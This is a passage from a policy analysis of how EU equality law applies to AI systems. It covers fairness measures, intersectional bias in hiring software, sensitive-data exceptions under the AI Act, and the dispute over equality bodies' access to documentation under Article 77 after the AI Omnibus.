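Better access to figures would not settle every case. Mittelstadt explains that researchers have developed hundreds of fairness measures, which can conflict when applied to the same system. One compares how often each group gets a positive result, as the ratio of 0.6 does. Another compares how often the system wrongly rejects suitable people from each group. An employer might prefer the second measure, but cannot know how well the people it rejected would have done the job. Mittelstadt considers the first measure appropriate for hiring, where past data probably reflect prejudice and nobody can agree on who the right candidates were.

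The choice of groups matters just as much. Suppose the employer adjusts its software so that it shortlists 320 men and 320 women, and each thousand includes 200 people from ethnic minorities:

| Group | Applicants | Shortlisted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority women | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Other women | 800 | 300 | 37.5% |
| Minority men | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Other men | 800 | 220 | 27.5% |

The rates for men and women are now equal, and those for minority and other applicants are close, at 30% and 32.5%. Yet minority women do far worse than anyone else. Mittelstadt therefore advises equality bodies to ask for results on several measures, including results for combined groups. A court might still reject a claim based on a combined group, because in *Parris* (2016) the Court of Justice refused to find discrimination on a combination of two grounds when neither ground alone was enough.

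A company can produce such a table only if it knows its applicants' ethnic origin, and the GDPR heavily restricts the use of such data. Article 10(5) of the AI Act made an exception. It allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion or health, where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They had to show that other data, including synthetic data, would not suffice, keep the sensitive data secure, and delete them afterwards. (Sex is not in this category of data, so the employer could calculate the original ratio of 0.6 without the exception.)

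The AI Omnibus moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it beyond providers of high-risk systems. In their March 2026 statement, Equinet and ENNHRI broadly supported using sensitive data for this purpose, subject to safeguards. A list of applicants' ethnic origins could itself be used to discriminate. But without such data, a company cannot check its software for ethnic bias and can sincerely claim to know of none. The exception allows companies to use the data but does not give claimants access to the results.

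Some disadvantages would remain outside equality law even with perfect data. Mittelstadt imagines a shop that charges more to people who use a certain web browser and have a certain search history. If most of these customers were over 60, the browser might be a proxy for age, and a claim would be possible where national law forbids age discrimination by shops. If they had nothing else in common, they would belong to no protected group. Equinet raised this gap in the position paper, and Germany's Data Ethics Commission had recommended in 2019 that legislators address it. Extending equality law to every group that software can create would be difficult, because almost all pricing and selection treats some group worse than another. The AI Act adds no new protected grounds, so customers who share only a browser and a search history have no discrimination claim in which the burden of proof could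 shift.

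## Who should enforce equality law

Most people cannot investigate an AI system themselves, so they depend on an authority with the power to demand documents and the skill to understand them. In 2020 it was far from settled which authority that should be.

### The case for product regulators

The White Paper proposed that national authorities cooperate on AI within a European framework. They would continue to check AI systems after sale, using the developers' records and, where appropriate, tests. The Commission thought this might be especially important where AI threatened fundamental rights. Existing regulators would keep their powers. The White Paper's examples included regulators of finance, medical devices, consumer protection and data protection, but not equality bodies. Gerards and Xenidis point out in *Algorithmic discrimination in Europe* that the Commission wanted to assess whether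 authorities could adequately enforce existing EU law to address the risks of AI.

The 2021 proposal gave the main role to market surveillance authorities, and good reasons support that choice. Under EU product law they can demand documents, inspect premises without warning and order a company to withdraw a product. The Parliament also wanted them to have permanent staff who understood AI, data computing and cybersecurity. If biased recruitment software were on sale in twenty countries, an order to correct it at the source would protect applicants to hundreds of employers, while a court ruling for one applicant would bind only the employer she sued.

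Companies would also rather deal with one authority than with many. Ireland has designated nine bodies, including the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC), under Article 77 of the AI Act, which gives national authorities that protect fundamental rights access to documentation on AI systems. In its *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025), a letter to the Irish government, IHREC acknowledged that companies might receive duplicate requests and suggested a single national gateway.

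### Equinet's case for equality bodies

In their joint introduction to the 2020 report, Equinet chair Šimonović Einwalter, Allen and Masters described equality bodies as best placed to lead national enforcement of equality law on AI, with help from other regulators and scientists. This is the closest available statement of Equinet's view on enforcement during the consultation. Šimonović Einwalter also argued in a speech for strong redress mechanisms and for involving equality experts early.

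Equinet explained its reasons more fully in 2023. Equality bodies can give victims legal advice or financial help, and their complaints procedures are free and simpler than going to court. Some can also sue in their own name without an identifiable victim, which helps when people rejected by software don't know that it discriminated against them. Equinet feared that equality bodies and market surveillance authorities could reach contradictory decisions about the same system if they worked separately.

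Market surveillance authorities also lack expertise in discrimination law. In *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal*, the European Disability Forum (EDF) explains that the AI Act treats bias as a product defect, much like a fault in a light bulb. But an engineer cannot tell from the software alone whether a gap between men's and women's selection rates is unlawful, because that depends partly on the employer's reasons for using the software.

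Allen and Masters describe a Finnish case that shows what an equality body can do under ordinary equality law. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took a credit-scoring case to a national tribunal, which found that a lender had discriminated by refusing a customer credit because of place of residence, gender, age and language. The Ombudsman needed another regulator to deal with the rest of the industry, so it then recommended that the financial regulator examine credit scoring at other institutions.

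Equinet probably overstated the powers of equality bodies when it claimed that more than 30 in the EU already decide cases and issue sanctions. The Czech Defender could only make recommendations, and Sweden's Ombudsman has to ask a separate board for a penalty. Independence is also a complicated advantage, because most equality bodies depend on government money and may have to investigate the government's own systems.

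### The survey of equality bodies

Allen and Masters surveyed all of Equinet's members online between July and September 2019. Thirty organisations replied, about three-fifths of the network. Their answers are a useful test of Equinet's argument.

| Finding | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Considering the impact of AI on equality | over 70% |
| Taking action or considering it | over 60% |
| Aware of a debate in their legislature on regulating AI | 70% |
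| Aware of a public debate on discrimination by AI | 60% |
| Actively considering work with other national organisations | about 50% |
| Not yet defining best practice | 70% |
| Unaware of the EU's work on AI | 30% |
| Knew nothing of national steps to apply the GDPR's rules on automated decisions | 7 |
| Knew nothing of national steps to apply the equivalent rules for police data | 12 |

Some organisations replied more than once, so the percentages may not exactly match the share of organisations. Members who did not answer the survey were probably less interested in AI than those who did, so the network as a whole was probably less prepared than these figures indicate.

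Most respondents did not seem to know how organisations in their countries were using AI. Many worried that they lacked the technical expertise and money to deal with it. They also rarely received complaints about AI from the public, which weakens Equinet's argument about contact with victims. People who do not know that software has rejected them have no reason to complain, so an equality body that waits for complaints will miss many of the cases where its help would matter most.

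Some members had nevertheless taken action. France's Defender of Rights criticised Parcoursup, the national university admissions platform, in April 2019. Another equality ombudsman, whose country Allen and Masters do not name, investigated a state-owned bank's use of an algorithm to assess the credit risk of a customer over 60, and the bank changed its rules. But Allen and Masters had the impression that members mostly acted on whatever cases reached them, and urged them to be more strategic.

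None of this shows that product regulators would have done better. Allen and Masters did not survey market surveillance authorities, which had no AI law to enforce in 2019 and little reason to study discrimination. The survey does suggest that new legal powers would have achieved little on their own, since an equality body cannot use a technical file that nobody on its staff understands. Capellà Ricart similarly argues in *The role of European equality bodies to address algorithmic discrimination* that equality bodies can play an essential role but do not always have the means to use their powers effectively.

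Allen and Masters drew much the same conclusion in their recommendations. They advised equality bodies to review their mandates and work out what resources they needed, and asked governments to provide secure funding and adequate powers. They thought it crucial that equality bodies could investigate and impose sanctions. The funding would have to cover recruiting or training an AI team and then maintaining it, but Allen and Masters did not estimate either cost. They mentioned one fairly cheap model, the British data protection regulator's appointment of a postdoctoral researcher in AI. They also wanted governments to create permanent structures for cooperation between equality bodies and the regulators of finance, data protection and product safety.

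### From the 2021 proposal to Article 77

The Commission's proposal already contained the two main powers of what became Article 77. Authorities protecting fundamental rights could obtain documentation on the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and if the documentation was not enough, they could ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test. In its 2021 feedback, Equinet welcomed the proposal overall but found its guarantees against discrimination insufficient, especially on monitoring, compliance and enforcement.

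Two recommendations in the position paper address this weakness. In Recommendation VII, Equinet asked for a legal duty to consult equality bodies whenever enforcement of the AI Act concerned equality, and for a clear division of labour among the authorities. In Recommendation VIII, it asked for compulsory, properly funded cooperation between them at national and European level. Its call for "a framework for cooperation of national competent authorities" repeats a phrase from the White Paper almost exactly, so Equinet may have carried this demand over from 2020.

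By 2023 Equinet had turned these ideas into amendments, some of its own and some from the Parliament. Their fate was mixed:

| Equinet's request in 2023 | AI Act as adopted in 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in accessible language and format | Article 77(1) requires this | Gained |
| A right to request tests when documents are unclear | Article 77(3) mentions only "insufficient" documents | Refused |
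| A duty to inform equality bodies immediately of risks to equality and cooperate fully | Article 79(2) requires both, but without "immediately" | Mostly gained |
| Power for equality bodies to require corrective action or a recall | Only market surveillance authorities can order these | Refused |
| A duty on regulators to cooperate with other authorities on discrimination | Article 74(10) tells member states to "facilitate coordination" | Diluted |
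| Help from equality bodies in training regulators' staff | Article 70(3) requires staff to understand fundamental rights, but omits this help | Diluted |
| A recital protecting equality bodies' powers and referring to new standards for them | Recital 157 protects their powers but omits the standards | Partly gained |

The requirement for accessible documents is valuable because, as Equinet had warned, the volume and complexity of technical files could defeat an equality body as effectively as a refusal to disclose them. *Article 77 Powers of Authorities Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler, 2024) reproduces the original wording, which is very close to Equinet's amendment. IHREC later argued that inaccessible documents are insufficient by definition, an interpretation that would restore the request about testing.

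The AI Act does not include the general duty to consult that Equinet wanted, but Article 82 contains a limited version. A market surveillance authority must consult the relevant Article 77 authority before ordering measures against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers fundamental rights. It must also inform Article 77 authorities of serious incidents involving breaches of fundamental rights law. IHREC was concerned that the Act is vague about timing. It wanted these authorities to be told of serious incidents on the same or the next working day, and to receive referrals even before a regulator had decided to open a formal evaluation.

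Refusing equality bodies a recall power is easier to defend. If every equality body could order a recall, a developer might face contradictory orders about the same software, which is the problem Equinet had warned about. A duty to consult equality bodies before each decision on discrimination would have used their expertise with less risk of conflict.

Suppose the rejected woman in the earlier hiring example complains to an equality body. Once the high-risk duties apply, the body could use Article 77 of the AI Act to obtain the software's technical documentation, which should include its accuracy for different groups, and probably the logs the employer has to keep. If these did not explain the gap between men and women, the body could request a test and would have to be closely involved in it. The Act's confidentiality rules mean it could not simply give her the file, but it could use what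 it learned to decide whether to open an inquiry or, where national law allows, go to court.

### The directives on standards for equality bodies

An equality body's ability to do all this depends largely on two 2024 directives that set minimum standards for equality bodies. The Commission opened the final consultation on them in December 2021, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches final phase of consultation on Equality Bodies Directive* (2021). Directive 2024/1500 covers equality between women and men at work. Directive 2024/1499 covers racial or ethnic origin, sex equality in social security and in goods and services, and discrimination at work based on religion or belief, disability, age or sexual orientation. It therefore requires equality bodies to cover the employment grounds that earlier EU law had left to national governments.

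Member states must guarantee the independence of equality bodies, give them enough staff, money and technical resources, and consult them in good time on laws that affect their work. IHREC argued that this funding should grow with the new tasks under Article 77. However, governments can choose whether equality bodies issue binding decisions or only opinions, so the directives do not guarantee the sanctions that Allen and Masters considered crucial.

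Article 8 of Directive 2024/1499 is the most useful provision for AI. It requires member states to let equality bodies establish the facts of a case and to give them effective rights to the information and documents they need to determine whether discrimination has occurred. These powers apply regardless of an AI system's risk category.

It is unclear how many governments put both directives into national law by the June 2026 deadline. Where a government has not done so, the directives cannot by themselves require a private company to hand over documents.

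### The dispute over direct access

The original Article 77 did not specify whom an authority should ask for documents, but it required the authority to tell the market surveillance authority about each request. This implies that the authority could send the request to someone else, normally the company that developed or used the system. In its AI Omnibus proposal, the Commission routed all Article 77 requests through the market surveillance authority.

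The Commission presented this as a way to clarify and strengthen cooperation between the authorities. According to the final text published by the Council of the EU, the Omnibus as a whole was meant to ease a compliance burden that had proved heavier than expected, without reducing protection. The new route spares companies separate requests from several authorities, and an equality body with weak investigative powers can benefit from the stronger powers of a market surveillance authority.

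Equinet and ENNHRI also objected to this change in the March 2026 statement that the College voor de Rechten van de Mens forwarded. They warned that market surveillance authorities could delay or filter information, that equality bodies would depend on those authorities' capacity and willingness to act, and that the extra work would burden the authorities. They argued that the change could conflict with Article 8 of Directive 2024/1499, and asked the legislators to preserve direct access. They also worried that a new duty of mutual assistance could strain equality bodies' resources and independence, and suggested moving the duty to a recital.

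The risk from delay depends on the evidence. Developers must keep technical documentation for ten years, so a delay of a few months should not matter much. But in some cases the AI Act requires employers to keep a system's logs for only six months, and an employer could delete them before a slow request arrives.

The legislators kept the indirect route, so under the amended *Article 77* authorities request information from the market surveillance authority, which must supply it in accessible language and a machine-readable format. EDF explains that the market surveillance authority must act without undue delay and, where necessary, obtain the material from the company. The legislators also kept the duty of mutual assistance. Equality bodies gained wider access, which is no longer limited to the high-risk uses in Annex III. IHREC had welcomed this part of the proposal, though it opposed the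 indirect route.

The final text also preserves any powers equality bodies have under other laws. This largely removes the conflict with Directive 2024/1499, because an equality body with a direct right to documents under national law can still exercise that right. EDRi considered this better than a text that blocked direct access, but still expected the new procedure to slow and weaken independent oversight. The compromise works best in countries that have transposed the directive well. Elsewhere, an equality body may have to rely entirely on the market surveillance authority, so the uneven protection Equinet complained about in 2023 could continue.

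There is no known reaction from Equinet to the final wording, and no known case of an equality body using Article 77. The Omnibus entered into force just before the powers were due to apply in August 2026, so the direct route ended before anybody could use it. Equality bodies may also have little documentation to request until December 2027, because the high-risk duties were delayed.
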